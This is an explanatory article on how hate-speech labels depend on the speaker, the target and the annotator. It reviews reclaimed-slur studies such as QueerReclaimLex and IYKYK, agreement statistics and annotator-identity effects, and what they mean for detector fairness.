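# Whether hate-speech labels depend on who is speaking, and what this means for the fairness of detectors

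## Speakers, targets and annotators: how a hate-speech label is made

Hate speech is, roughly, speech that attacks people for belonging to a group, such as a race, a religion, a nationality or a sex. Many countries punish it and most social media companies forbid it. Since no staff could read every post on a large platform, companies and researchers have built software to detect it. A detector may be a classifier, which is a program that learns from thousands of examples, or a general language model instructed to judge a post. Researchers score both kinds against labels, which are verdicts such as "hateful" or "harmless" from human readers called annotators. If the right verdict depends partly on who wrote the post, a detector given only the words can misjudge some writers' posts far more often than others'.

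### What counts as hate speech

Hate speech has no single agreed definition. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines it broadly as any communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, "on the basis of who they are", and notes that international law has no universal definition. *Hate Speech*, Barnes's (2022) entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Robert Post's four bases for a definition: the harm the speech causes, the kinds of words in it, its connection to dignity, and the ideas it conveys. Post thought a definition must be justified by the results it achieves, so a court and a website may reasonably want different ones.

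*Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) sets out five decisions for anyone who builds a dataset: which groups count as targets, whether socially dominant groups are among them, whether the speaker matters, what reference to the group a text must contain, and how serious its likely effects must be.

Offensive language differs from hate speech in that it is abusive or profane but does not target a protected group. Khurana and colleagues give the example "They should lock you up!", which is a threat but becomes hate speech only when the writer adds a slur for the victim's group. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, made an early attempt to train a classifier to distinguish hateful language from merely offensive language, with a third category for text that is neither.

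The other related term is toxicity, which became common largely through Perspective API, a free scoring tool from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw's *How it Works* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. The comment doesn't have to target a group. Swearing at a referee can therefore be toxic without being hateful, while a polite essay arguing that some race is inferior is hateful even if nobody finds it rude. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the tool and found that some researchers had used the toxicity score to measure hate speech without mentioning that the two concepts differ.

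Definitions of hate speech disagree most sharply about whether it includes attacks on dominant groups, such as men or white Americans. Moran's definition, quoted in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021), limits hate speech to hatred against "traditionally disadvantaged groups". The definition used for Measuring Hate Speech, a dataset from the University of California, Berkeley, also includes "power-dominant groups", according to *DefVerify* (2024). Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy for Facebook and Instagram protects people on the basis of characteristics such as race, sex and national origin, regardless of whether their group is dominant. This equal treatment can differ from how users judge severity. Facebook (2019) told a policy meeting that its own research found "boys are gross" seemed less severe to people than the same remark about the trans community, though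 both broke the rules.

The argument for treating dominant and non-dominant groups differently is that an attack on people without power can do far more damage. Khurana and colleagues also describe a middle course, in which a call for violence against a dominant group counts as hate speech but a milder insult does not. Of the twenty English datasets they reviewed, only four limit hate speech to attacks on non-dominant groups, and nearly all the rest leave this unspecified. If a detector is trained under one rule and tested under another, some of its measured errors will reflect the difference in definitions.

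### From a post to a label

Take an invented post: "Never let a Belgian split the bill. They can't count."

The post can become training data only if someone includes it in a sample. Hate speech is rare. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, drew random samples from a single day of Twitter in September 2022 and found that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, averaged over eight languages. A researcher who labels 10,000 random tweets can therefore expect about 29 hateful examples. Because that is little to train on, most researchers look for samples with more hate speech. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets and found that the builders of 73 had searched by keyword. Keyword searches return many slurs, including those that people use harmlessly among themselves. They would probably miss the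 Belgian post because it contains no slurs.

*A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) reports that crowdsourced datasets mostly rely on about three judgements per text. Tonneau and colleagues likewise gave each tweet to three native speakers, who saw only the text, without the speaker's name, profile or earlier conversation. This is the normal arrangement, and none of the twenty datasets that Khurana and colleagues reviewed uses a definition that takes account of who is speaking. Information about the speaker is often unavailable.

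Labels also depend on the instructions annotators receive. Prescriptive guidelines set out a rule and ask annotators to apply it, even if they disagree with it. Descriptive guidelines ask for the annotator's own view, so disagreement is part of the result. The Belgian post looks like a violation under a prescriptive guideline modelled on Meta's policy, which forbids allegations of stupidity based on national origin, but under a descriptive guideline annotators could label it either way. Wang and colleagues found that the papers behind 17% of the datasets report no definition. *Explain the Flag* (2026) had existing datasets relabelled under its own definition, and the new labels generally agreed poorly with the old ones.

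If two annotators mark the post harmless and one marks it hateful, a majority vote labels it harmless and the dissent goes unrecorded. Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 48 used a majority vote, 27 used extra annotators, and nine left out the posts on which people disagreed. The papers for 78 datasets report nothing about the annotators' demographics, so nobody can later check whether the outvoted annotator was the only Belgian.

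### From labels to removals

Training adjusts a classifier until its scores for the example posts come close to their labels. The classifier then gives any new post a score, usually between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a post is flagged. Researchers using Perspective often chose an ad hoc threshold such as 0.7, as Hartmann and colleagues complain, and the score does not correspond to severity, prevalence or the share of people who would object. (Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day.) A language model can return a verdict without being trained on these labels, but researchers still use the labels to evaluate it.

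The grading starts from a table of counts. Here are invented ones for 1,000 posts.

| | Detector flags | Detector does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label says hateful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Label says harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of hateful posts that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, here 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 0.71, and it falls sharply if either is low. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the detector flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. This rate matters most to an innocent writer, and researchers can calculate it separately for different groups of speakers. Researchers calculate all four measures as if the labels were correct. If annotators wrongly marked a group's jokes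 as hateful, flagging those jokes would raise a detector's recall.

A 5% false positive rate can make a detector very imprecise on a real platform, where few posts are hateful. If 10% of posts are hateful, a detector with that rate and 80% recall has a precision of 64%. If only 0.29% are hateful, it catches 232 of the 290 hateful posts in every 100,000 but also flags nearly 5,000 harmless ones, so precision drops to about 4%. Raising the threshold restores some precision but lowers recall. Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall, either for Perspective or for the open-source classifiers they tried. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (2025), which returned a verdict rather than a score, reached high recall only with very low precision. The classifiers were better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, so the scores can help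 decide which posts human moderators read first.

Annotators need a measure of their own, because raw agreement flatters them. Read the table again as if the rows were one annotator and the columns another. They agree on 935 posts of 1,000. But one says "hateful" 10% of the time and the other 12.5%, so two people labelling at random at those rates would agree on 0.10 × 0.125 + 0.90 × 0.875, or 80%, of posts. Cohen's kappa is the part of the remaining distance that they actually cover:

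κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.935 − 0.80) / 0.20 ≈ 0.68

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. These values mean the same for Krippendorff's alpha, which can also handle many annotators, missing labels and graded answers. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators. Tonneau and colleagues' annotators, who were trained and had a written rule, reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50, with a range from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. Because labels define a detector's task, the detector can hardly be more exact than they are.

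Removal is the last step, but hateful tweets often stay up. When Tonneau and colleagues checked again after five months, 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone, including any that users had deleted themselves. Harmless tweets had disappeared almost as often.

### Three people and one sentence

Three identities bear on the label of the Belgian post: those of its speaker, its target and its annotator.

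The post is a joke at the writer's own expense if the writer is Belgian, but it may be an old neighbourly tease or a plain insult if the writer is a foreigner. Meta allows people to use otherwise forbidden language about themselves if their intention is clear, and says it may remove a post when the intention is unclear. The word "they" makes it less clear that a Belgian author is talking about their own group. The speaker's rank can matter too. Khurana and colleagues point out that a derogatory remark does more harm when it comes from someone with power over the people it targets.

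Changing the target can change the label. "Never let a plumber split the bill" is at worst rude, because an occupation alone is not a protected characteristic. "Never let a refugee split the bill" will strike many readers as nastier than the original. Yet Meta protects people on the basis of refugee status only from its most severe class of attack, and insults to intelligence belong to the milder class. As the policy is worded, the Belgian version therefore breaks the rules and the refugee version does not. A definition limited to disadvantaged groups would reverse these results.

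The label can depend on the annotator even when the speaker and target stay the same. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had suffered harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. When three annotators label a post by majority vote, replacing one can reverse a two-to-one result.

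### Two reasons why a label may depend on the speaker

Researchers can specify the speaker in the question they ask annotators. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), annotators read posts containing slurs and judged whether a moderation model should report them, assuming either that the author belonged to the group the slur targets or that the author did not. An answer given under such an assumption is a speaker-conditional label. There are two very different explanations for a label that changes with the speaker.

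One reason the speaker matters is that their identity can be part of what the words mean. A sentence mocking Belgians is self-mockery when a Belgian says it, but not when a foreigner does. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without contempt, are the best-known example. But Khurana and colleagues would still count it as hate speech if a speaker repeated an insult to their own group in order to justify it.

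The other explanation is that the judge is prejudiced and hears hostility in harmless words because of who says them. Machines can make a similar mistake. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, reported in *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as "toxic"* that Perspective gave the sentence "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" a 32% probability of toxicity. When "a French man" replaced "a Black woman", the figure was 3%. Agreeing with a comment is the same act whoever does it, so the meaning of the sentences cannot justify the gap.

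The two explanations require opposite behaviour from a detector. If the correct label for a text is the same for two speakers, the detector should treat them alike, and any difference in its output is an error. If the correct label differs between them, a detector that treats them alike must be wrong about one of them. Making the detector ignore the speaker would therefore fix the error on the comment of agreement but guarantee a mistake on the Belgian joke.

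Hartmann and colleagues want future tools to accept information about who is speaking, and to report when it is missing. That information would help a detector judge the joke, but for the comment of agreement it would only give a biased detector another basis for its bias. Detectors that see only text can also be biased, because people describe themselves in their posts and write in dialect. Perspective disproportionately flagged African American English, a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak.

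A shift in the labels alone isn't enough to tell which explanation applies, and both may. Suppose annotators label the Belgian joke as not hateful when they believe a Belgian or Dutch author wrote it, but as hateful when they believe a Moroccan did. A difference in meaning could have explained a gap between the Belgian and the two foreigners. It is a much less plausible explanation for a gap between the two foreigners, unless some history between the groups changes what the joke means.

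## How the assumed speaker changes the judgement of the same words

The speaker's influence on judgement is clearest with slurs. A gay man who greets a friend with the f-slur and a stranger who shouts it from a passing car use the same word, but few people would want a moderator to treat them alike. Philosophers of language disagree about what a group changes when it reclaims a slur, and so about how the speaker's identity matters.

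### What a group changes when it reclaims a slur

The philosopher Robin Jeshion distinguishes two kinds of reclamation. In pride reclamation, as Jusińska (2021) explains it, members of the target group deliberately call themselves by the slur to show open pride in belonging and so change other people's attitudes. The usual example is "queer". In insular reclamation, for which the usual example is the n-word, members use the slur with one another out of camaraderie and need not intend to change anybody's mind. The earliest uses resemble mock insults between friends, though Jeshion thinks later ones quickly become political. Pride reclamation presents the word as an acceptable name for the group, so outsiders can use it too, as when a straight lecturer teaches a course in queer studies. Because insular reclamation doesn't present the word this way, a white lecturer who tried the equivalent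 with the n-word would be in serious trouble.

Pavone (2024), in *Slur reclamation, irony, and resilience*, explains reclaimed uses of a slur as irony, with the slur's meaning unchanged. The simplest explanation, which Pavone calls the ambiguity thesis, is that the slur acquires a second, harmless meaning. One objection to this thesis is the "appropriation worry". Anybody can use "bank" to mean the side of a river. If the n-word had gained a friendly meaning in the same way, anybody should be able to use it in that sense, yet most people think outsiders can't.

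Popa-Wyatt argues in *Reclamation* (2020) that a speaker who slurs somebody takes a dominant role in the conversation and pushes the target into a subordinate one. On this account, the speaker's group membership matters because people who belong to a group will struggle to claim that they rank above it.

These accounts have different implications for labels. If a slur is ambiguous, the speaker's identity is only a clue to the intended meaning, and a friendly tone or a longer conversation might reveal it as well. If a slur assigns rank, an outsider's friendly tone may not be enough to make it harmless. Neither account implies that every in-group use is harmless, because a gay man can use the f-word to express contempt for another gay man.

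Some evidence suggests that a slur keeps its old meaning even after people reclaim it. *Implicit attitudes evoked by a singular American slur* reports that Black Americans who had consciously reclaimed the n-word showed about as much automatic negativity towards it as white Americans did, after the researchers controlled for general racial attitudes. Participants reacted less negatively to the form ending in -a than to the one ending in -er, and this difference was larger among Black Americans. But even those who had reclaimed the word reacted more negatively to the -a form than to "Black". An annotator from the speaker's own group may therefore understand that a use is friendly and still dislike seeing it.

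### Experiments that vary the speaker

To measure the speaker's effect, researchers have to keep the words fixed and change who says them. *Perceptions of profanity* (2014) describes an experiment in which 134 participants from a university in the southern United States read stories about a frustrated shop customer who swears. Each participant read only about Black customers or only about white ones, while the customer's sex and the swear word varied from story to story. Participants rated the n-word as more offensive from white customers than from Black ones, but they rated two ordinary swear words as more offensive from Black customers.

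The reversal helps to separate a difference in meaning from prejudice. An ordinary swear word means the same thing whoever says it, so the harsher ratings of Black customers for swearing look like bias. These ratings also show that general leniency toward Black speakers does not explain how participants rated the n-word. No participant rated both Black and white customers, so they had little opportunity to adjust their answers to look fair.

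Other well-known experiments on slurs keep the speaker's race fixed. O'Dea, Miller and colleagues (2015), in *Out of bounds*, always had a white speaker address a Black person, and varied the form of the n-word and whether the two were friends or strangers. O'Dea and Saucier (2020), in *Perceptions of Racial Slurs Used by Black Individuals Toward White Individuals*, always had a Black speaker address a white person, and compared both forms of the n-word with "buddy", a non-racial insult and a slur for white people. Comparing the two papers cannot isolate the effect of the speaker's race, because the target's race changes too.

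The later paper shows how much listeners can differ over the same speaker. According to ZME Science (2020), 324 white participants read a short story about a Black person using a slur. They generally reacted positively when the n-word was addressed to someone white. Those who found this use threatening judged it more negatively and were more willing to see prejudice against Black people as justified.

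The speaker's identity can matter even when the speaker uses no slur. In *Is It Because I’m Black?* (2025), African American participants who experienced a microaggression, a small slight that hints at bias, felt less bad about it when the experimenter was also African American. They may have heard a different meaning, or given a member of their own group the benefit of the doubt.

Speakers who belong to the targeted group can still make a bad impression by reclaiming a slur. Kellogg Insight's *To Reclaim a Slur or Reject It* reports seven studies. In most of them, participants observed someone from a stigmatised group either reclaim or reject a slur. Observers judged those who reclaimed it less likeable, and less likely to be hired or promoted.

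### QueerReclaimLex: one sentence, two imagined authors

Psychologists usually ask how offensive a remark is, whereas detectors classify posts as harmful or not. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) collected judgements of whether the same text was harmful when written by each of two imagined authors. The researchers started with 3 million tweets by about 3,000 people who give non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They picked tweets that apparently used a slur without contempt but that Detoxify, an open-source classifier, rated highly toxic. They then removed the slurs, which left 109 templates such as "intergenerational [slur] friendships are soooo important". They filled each gap with eight different words, ranging from "queer" and "sissy" to the f-word, and named the dataset QueerReclaimLex.

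Six gender-queer annotators labelled the items. Gender-queer here means people whose gender falls outside social norms, including transgender and non-binary people. Two annotators judged whether each item was harmful if the author belonged to the group that the slur names, and whether it was harmful if the author did not. They could also answer "uncertain". The share of items judged harmful was 15.5% with an in-group author and 82.4% with an out-group author.

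Some of this enormous difference came from the instructions. The definition of harm given to the annotators lists eleven things an author might do. Nine of them, including using a slur pejoratively and stereotyping a minority, count as harmful only if an out-group member does them. An in-group author could meet the definition only by causing someone reasonable fear of injury or by defending an oppressive system such as sexism. Annotators who followed this definition would have produced a gap even if they thought the speaker's identity was irrelevant.

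The rule can't fully explain these judgements, because it applies only to outsiders' pejorative uses of a slur, not to every use. Dorn and colleagues chose these tweets because the slurs in them looked non-derogatory. The annotators evidently thought that most of the tweets became pejorative, or harmful in some other listed way, when an outsider wrote them.

For 464 items, both annotators thought the wording itself implied an in-group author, which made an outsider an odd speaker to imagine. One template ends "some of us are actually really dumb", where "us" means the people the slur names. An outsider who wrote that would be pretending to belong, which may seem worse than ordinary slur use. The lower figure, 15.5%, also reflects the choice of tweets. Dorn and colleagues set out to find harmless uses by non-binary people, so the figure does not estimate how often in-group slurs do harm on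 a real platform.

Missing items are a smaller problem. Eight words in 109 templates make 872 items, but the in-group results cover only 752 and the out-group results only 641. Dorn and colleagues removed 88 items on which annotators gave opposite answers, and do not explain why the others are missing. In the worst case for the finding, every missing item would be harmful from an in-group author and harmless from an outsider. The rates would then be about 27% and 61%, if the two reported percentages refer to the sets of 752 and 641. The gap would shrink from 67 points to 34, which is still large.

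Two of the annotators also recorded how each post used its slur, which gives some idea of what people were reacting to. Annotators were more likely to judge an in-group author harmful when the post applied the slur to another person or a group, or used it sarcastically. Most of the sarcastic posts were also aimed at someone. Annotators never objected when an in-group author recalled someone's use of the slur or used it in a sexual sense. They were more tolerant of outsiders who recalled or quoted a slur, discussed the word or the group's identity, or objected to someone else's abuse. But they were often unsure about these uses, giving 221 "uncertain" labels for outsiders and 82 for in-group authors.

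The annotators did not simply accept the word from members and reject it from outsiders. Popa-Wyatt's account fits the in-group cases fairly well, because a member who slurs someone else may be claiming a higher rank even within the group.

### Three slurs and three communities

Christina Chance and colleagues extended this approach to Black people and women in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, published in April 2026. They gathered about 12,000 posts from X, added texts from existing datasets, and selected 100 texts for each of three slurs: the f-word, the b-word and the n-word. Each annotator chose a slur reclaimed by a community they belonged to and labelled all 100 of its posts. Annotators received no training and were asked to rely on their own experience. For each post, they gave one label assuming an in-group author and another assuming an out-group author.

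The paper gives the number of annotators inconsistently. In one passage, nine people label the f-word and six the b-word, but in others these numbers are reversed. The counts in the appendix show that six people labelled the f-word, nine the b-word and six the n-word, since they add up to 600, 900 and 600 answers per question, with 100 posts for each word. The percentages below are calculated from the same counts, leaving out blank answers.

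| | f-word | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Would report, in-group author | 29% | 41% | 24% |
| Would report, out-group author | 56% | 56% | 54% |
| Krippendorff's alpha, in-group author | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, out-group author | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

Whether annotators assumed the author was an insider or an outsider changed their judgements by about 30 percentage points for the n-word, 28 for the f-word and 16 for the b-word. The gap was smallest for the b-word because annotators were least lenient towards insiders who used it. They judged outsiders almost identically across the three slurs.

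A likely reason is that fewer b-word posts looked like reclaimed uses of the word. Even when told to assume the author belonged to the in-group, annotators saw neither pride nor insular reclamation in 64% of b-word judgements, compared with 51% for the f-word and 27% for the n-word. The b-word often strengthened an insult aimed at someone else, as in "son of a b-word", and people of every gender use it. Knowing that the author is a woman does little to soften such an insult.

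The gaps are much smaller than the 67 points in QueerReclaimLex. Chance and colleagues did not include the speaker's identity in a definition of harm, and their sample contained many plainly abusive posts. Their question was also stricter, because someone can find a post harmful without wanting a machine to report it.

Chance and colleagues then ran a regression to find out when an annotator's decision changed with the author. They write that the results are not statistically significant because there is too little data, yet their table marks many coefficients as significant at the 1% level. The cautious verdict seems right, because the hundreds of judgements come from only six or nine people reading the same 100 posts.

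The coefficients are only hints, but they differ between slurs. Decisions changed more often when the annotator saw pride reclamation than when they saw none, by 42 percentage points for the f-word, 17 for the b-word and 12 for the n-word. Compared with posts that discussed identity, decisions changed 56 points more often when someone quoted the n-word, but 14 points less often when someone quoted the b-word. In QueerReclaimLex, quoting a slur made an outsider's post more acceptable. If the n-word result holds up, quotation may not do the same for a white person who uses the n-word, and a moderator could not apply one rule about quotation to every slur.

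### Disagreement inside a community

The annotators agreed little with one another, which the group averages do not show. The highest alpha for any question about any of the slurs was 0.33, for whether a use of the b-word was derogatory when annotators assumed nothing about the author. All the annotators of a slur agreed on the kind of reclamation in only 3% to 7% of posts, and in nearly all of these they agreed that there was no reclamation.

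Annotators agreed least about whether to report posts in which outsiders use the n-word, even though this case has the best-known social rule. Alpha was −0.06, slightly worse than chance. Annotators may have followed firm personal rules that conflicted. If half of them reported every such post and the other half reported none, each person would be consistent, but alpha would still be negative.

Some disagreement came from the posts themselves. Annotators found posts that used the b-word for actual dogs and the f-word for cigarettes, its meaning in British slang. One person took a post mocking women for wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense.

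The seven annotators who gave interviews described deeper differences. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as belonging mainly to cisgender gay men, and therefore as out-group language. This is a problem because annotators are asked to "suppose the author is in-group", but a trans woman and a gay man may have different groups in mind, and a form that records both as LGBTQIA+ will not show the difference. QueerReclaimLex has a similar problem. Four of its annotators answered questions about themselves, and all four identified with "queer" but only two with the f-word.

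Both people interviewed about the b-word grew up hearing it mainly as an insult to women and learned of its reclaimed uses later, through college, social media and wider communities. They thought older speakers used it mostly to demean. The two who discussed the n-word agreed that only in-group members should use it. One of them said that the -er ending signals malice more strongly than the -a ending, and that even in-group uses can express contempt for people of a lower class.

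Similar differences appear outside the small sample of people interested in AI that Chance and colleagues recruited. Pew Research Center's *How Americans see the state of race relations* (2019) reported that Black women and older Black adults were more likely than other Black Americans to say that a Black person should never use the n-word. According to a lecture notice from the Center for Language Science (2026), many people believe that hip-hop artists and comedians turned the -a form into a term of affection, while others still insist that both forms are the same slur and that no context excuses either. With only six annotators, the label on a post could easily depend on how many of them are over 60.

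People often cannot tell who is speaking, but they also disagree about what a given speaker may say. In *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) asked 33 volunteers to label sentences containing queer slang and compared their answers with those of the project's main annotator. Agreement on Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure, averaged 0.66 on whether a sentence was harmful but only 0.22 on whether its author belonged to the group. Yet even when Chance and colleagues told their annotators which author to assume, agreement on what to report was still poor.

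### Why one study found agreement and the other did not

Dorn and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 for in-group authors and 0.60 for out-group authors, both far above any value in the table. If both sets of figures were right, gender-queer annotators would appear to share a clear standard that the other communities lack.

The kappas look too high, however. The annotators gave the same answer on 83% of items with an in-group author, which would produce a kappa of 0.80 only if chance agreement were 15%. But two people who spread their answers evenly over three options agree 33% of the time by chance, and more often if both favour the same option. Dorn and colleagues may have used a version of kappa that gives partial credit when one annotator says "uncertain", though they do not say so.

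For out-group authors, the annotators' raw agreement was 69.5%. If 82.4% of individual answers were "harmful", as in the final labels, chance would produce about 69% agreement. This estimate is rough because the 82.4% covers only the items that were kept, but the annotators may have agreed little better than chance about out-group authors.

Raw agreement is a fairer basis for comparison. The alphas and reporting rates in *IYKYK* imply that two randomly chosen annotators would agree on about 61% to 70% of posts with an in-group author, and on 47% to 63% with an out-group author. Dorn and colleagues' annotators agreed more often, at 83% and 69.5%, but this gap is much smaller than the one between 0.80 and 0.17.

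The study designs can account for much of the remaining difference in agreement. Dorn and colleagues' guidelines were prescriptive and settled most in-group cases in advance, whereas Chance and colleagues' were descriptive. The posts differed too. QueerReclaimLex consists of sentences chosen because their slurs looked harmless, each repeated with different words in the slur's place. These are easier to label consistently than Chance and colleagues' mixture of jokes, song lyrics, abuse and references to cigarettes. Unanimity is harder to reach with nine annotators than with two, but a larger number does not in itself lower alpha, which compares annotators in pairs.

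We can't tell from this how much of the difference is due to the rule and how much to the posts. One way to test it would be to have two groups of annotators from the same community label the *IYKYK* posts, with only one group given Dorn and colleagues' definition.

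## How the annotator's identity and the target group change the label

The annotators in *IYKYK* judged slurs that their own communities had reclaimed, but most labels come from people with no such tie to the target. The Berkeley dataset, Measuring Hate Speech, is unusual because it records who the annotators were. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 74% of them were white and 9% Black, while Black people made up a third of the racial targets they marked. The imbalance matters only if white and Black annotators label the same comments differently. Raw labels can't show whether they do, because a comment may get a low rating either because it is mild or because its annotator is tolerant.

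### Separating a hateful comment from a severe annotator

Exam boards have the same problem, since a low mark can mean a weak essay or a harsh examiner. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, therefore applied a model from educational testing to the Berkeley data, in which 10,000 people rated 50,000 comments. Annotators answered ten questions about each comment, on matters such as disrespect, insult, dehumanisation and violence. Item response theory treats each answer as the result of four quantities:

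log (chance of a rating ÷ chance of the rating just below it) = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the annotator − difficulty of that step on the scale

A question about genocide is more "difficult" than one about disrespect, because a comment has to be more hateful to get a high rating on it. A severe annotator gives lower hatefulness ratings, just as a severe examiner gives lower marks. Suppose a comment's hatefulness is 1 and both difficulties are 0. An annotator with a severity of 0 then has odds of about 2.7 to 1 of choosing the higher of two neighbouring ratings, while an annotator with a severity of 1 has even odds. Researchers can estimate hatefulness, severity and the two difficulties because annotators' assignments overlap. If somebody gives low ratings to comments that everyone else rated highly, the main effect is to raise the estimate of that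 person's severity.

Sachdeva and colleagues estimated annotators' severity separately for comments targeting Black people and comments targeting white people, and could compare the two estimates for 4,276 annotators. For the median Black annotator, the odds of giving the higher rating were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black as when the target was white. For the median white annotator, the figure was 0.97. The difference for Black annotators would raise a 50% chance of the higher rating to 59%, which would change some labels but far from all. The figure for white annotators is probably close to 1 partly because they dominated the pool that sets the average.

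This method corrects for annotators who are strict or lenient in general, but it cannot show who is right, because a comment's hatefulness score comes from the same mostly white pool of annotators. If Black annotators recognise an allusion that others miss, the model will largely attribute this to their sensitivity rather than to the comment's hatefulness. Sachdeva and colleagues avoid the word "bias" for this reason.

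The study also examined two comments that more than 50 people had rated. One told a Black woman to shut up and called her the b-word. Black annotators found it more disrespectful, insulting, humiliating and hateful than white annotators did, though both groups gave similar ratings for violence. The other argued that women don't need to be funny because they can get sex without it. Women found this more insulting and humiliating than men did, but both sexes generally agreed that it was not hate speech. A dataset with only a yes-or-no hate-speech label would have missed this disagreement between men and women, though it would have recorded the one between Black and white annotators.

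Annotator characteristics other than race also mattered. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to see hate in comments about Black people, relative to comments about white people. The same was true of women compared with men, queer annotators compared with straight ones, and non-religious annotators compared with Christians. Income and education made no significant difference.

### Groups that are no harsher about attacks on themselves

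When Sachdeva and colleagues extended the model to eight racial categories, they found a significant own-group effect for white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern annotators. They found none for Latinx annotators, despite having plenty of data. They suggest that Latinx annotators may react differently from one another, which seems plausible because the category covers many nationalities. A Cuban American, for example, may not feel attacked by a comment about Mexicans. The remaining categories had too few annotators to tell.

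Giorgi and colleagues tested many more characteristics in the same corpus, using 135,556 labels from 8,472 people. For all the posts aimed at a group, they compared its members' labels with everyone else's labels on the same posts. The difference was significant for 16 of the 29 characteristics. Members labelled more harshly in ten of these cases, which is the expected in-group effect, and more leniently in the other six.

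To measure the size of the effect, Giorgi and colleagues looked only at pairs of labels that differ. Their measure, intensity, is the share of these pairs in which the group's member gave the more hateful label minus the share in which the outsider did. It was mostly within 0.25 of zero. At 0.25, the member gave the more hateful label in about 62% of disagreements and the outsider in 38%. The effect was much stronger for a few groups, including transgender people, people over about 60, and Mormons, but these results need caution because the samples were small. The published counts imply that fewer than 70 of the annotators were transgender and 60 were Mormon. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) reports that only 1.5% of the labels in this corpus marked an age group as the target.

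The researchers then tested every pairing of an annotator characteristic with a target, whether or not the two matched. Of 1,950 pairings, 900 showed a significant difference. (Language models told to play the same annotators produced only 65 significant differences.) Older annotators labelled more harshly than younger ones across many targets, and religious annotators more harshly than atheists. Some of the largest differences did not involve annotators defending their own group. Men labelled posts about gay people more harshly than other annotators did, and were the harsher side in 87% of disagreements (an intensity of 0.74).

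Giorgi and colleagues' counting method may exaggerate some of these differences. They compare every label from inside a group with every label from outside it, so a post labelled by two members and two outsiders supplies four pairs, but a post labelled by 50 of each supplies 2,500. The corpus averages 3.5 labels per post with a standard deviation of 27, so a few posts have very many labels and could dominate the results. The method also can't support their conclusion that annotators in general underrate hate against migrant workers and transgender people, because it only compares annotators with one another. Showing that all of them were too lenient would require a standard independent of the annotators.

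### What a pool of insiders sees

Most crowdsourced labels come from whoever accepts the job. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues from Google and Jigsaw recruited annotators by identity instead. They set up three pools of young Americans: one African American, one LGBTQ, and a control pool of people in neither group. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments from news sites. The researchers had selected two thirds of the comments for mentioning Black or LGBTQ people.

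The average differences were small. Compared with the control pool, the LGBTQ pool had about 4% higher odds of giving a more toxic rating, and the African American pool did not differ significantly. For attacks on someone's identity, the odds were about 10% higher in the LGBTQ pool and 6% higher in the African American pool. African American annotators were slightly less likely than the control pool to call a comment an insult. Recruitment may have reduced the differences, because the vendor chose the people who scored highest on a test with approved answers about toxicity.

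The average difference between two pools' ratings can be near zero even when they often disagree, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. On 12.4% of comments, the African American and control pools' average ratings were at least one point apart on a four-point scale, and each pool was harsher about half the time. The share was nearly identical for the LGBTQ pool. About 71% of these disputed comments mentioned an identity, compared with about half of the comments on which the pools agreed exactly.

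Some of the disputed comments suggest why. In one, the commenter remarked that a news story had failed to mention that a killer was black and his victims white. All five African American annotators called it toxic, and none of the control annotators did. But four of the five control annotators objected to "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family", while no LGBTQ annotator did. Greater sensitivity among members of the group discussed would explain only the first case. They apparently noticed an insinuation in the first comment and recognised sympathy in the second.

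However, these examples come from the hundred comments with the largest gaps, and chance alone would produce some large gaps. If half of all people would call a comment toxic, then about once in 500 times, everyone in one random group of five will call it toxic and no one in another will. Comments about identity may also be more contentious within every pool, which would create more gaps between pools. A second control pool would have shown how much disagreement to expect from chance.

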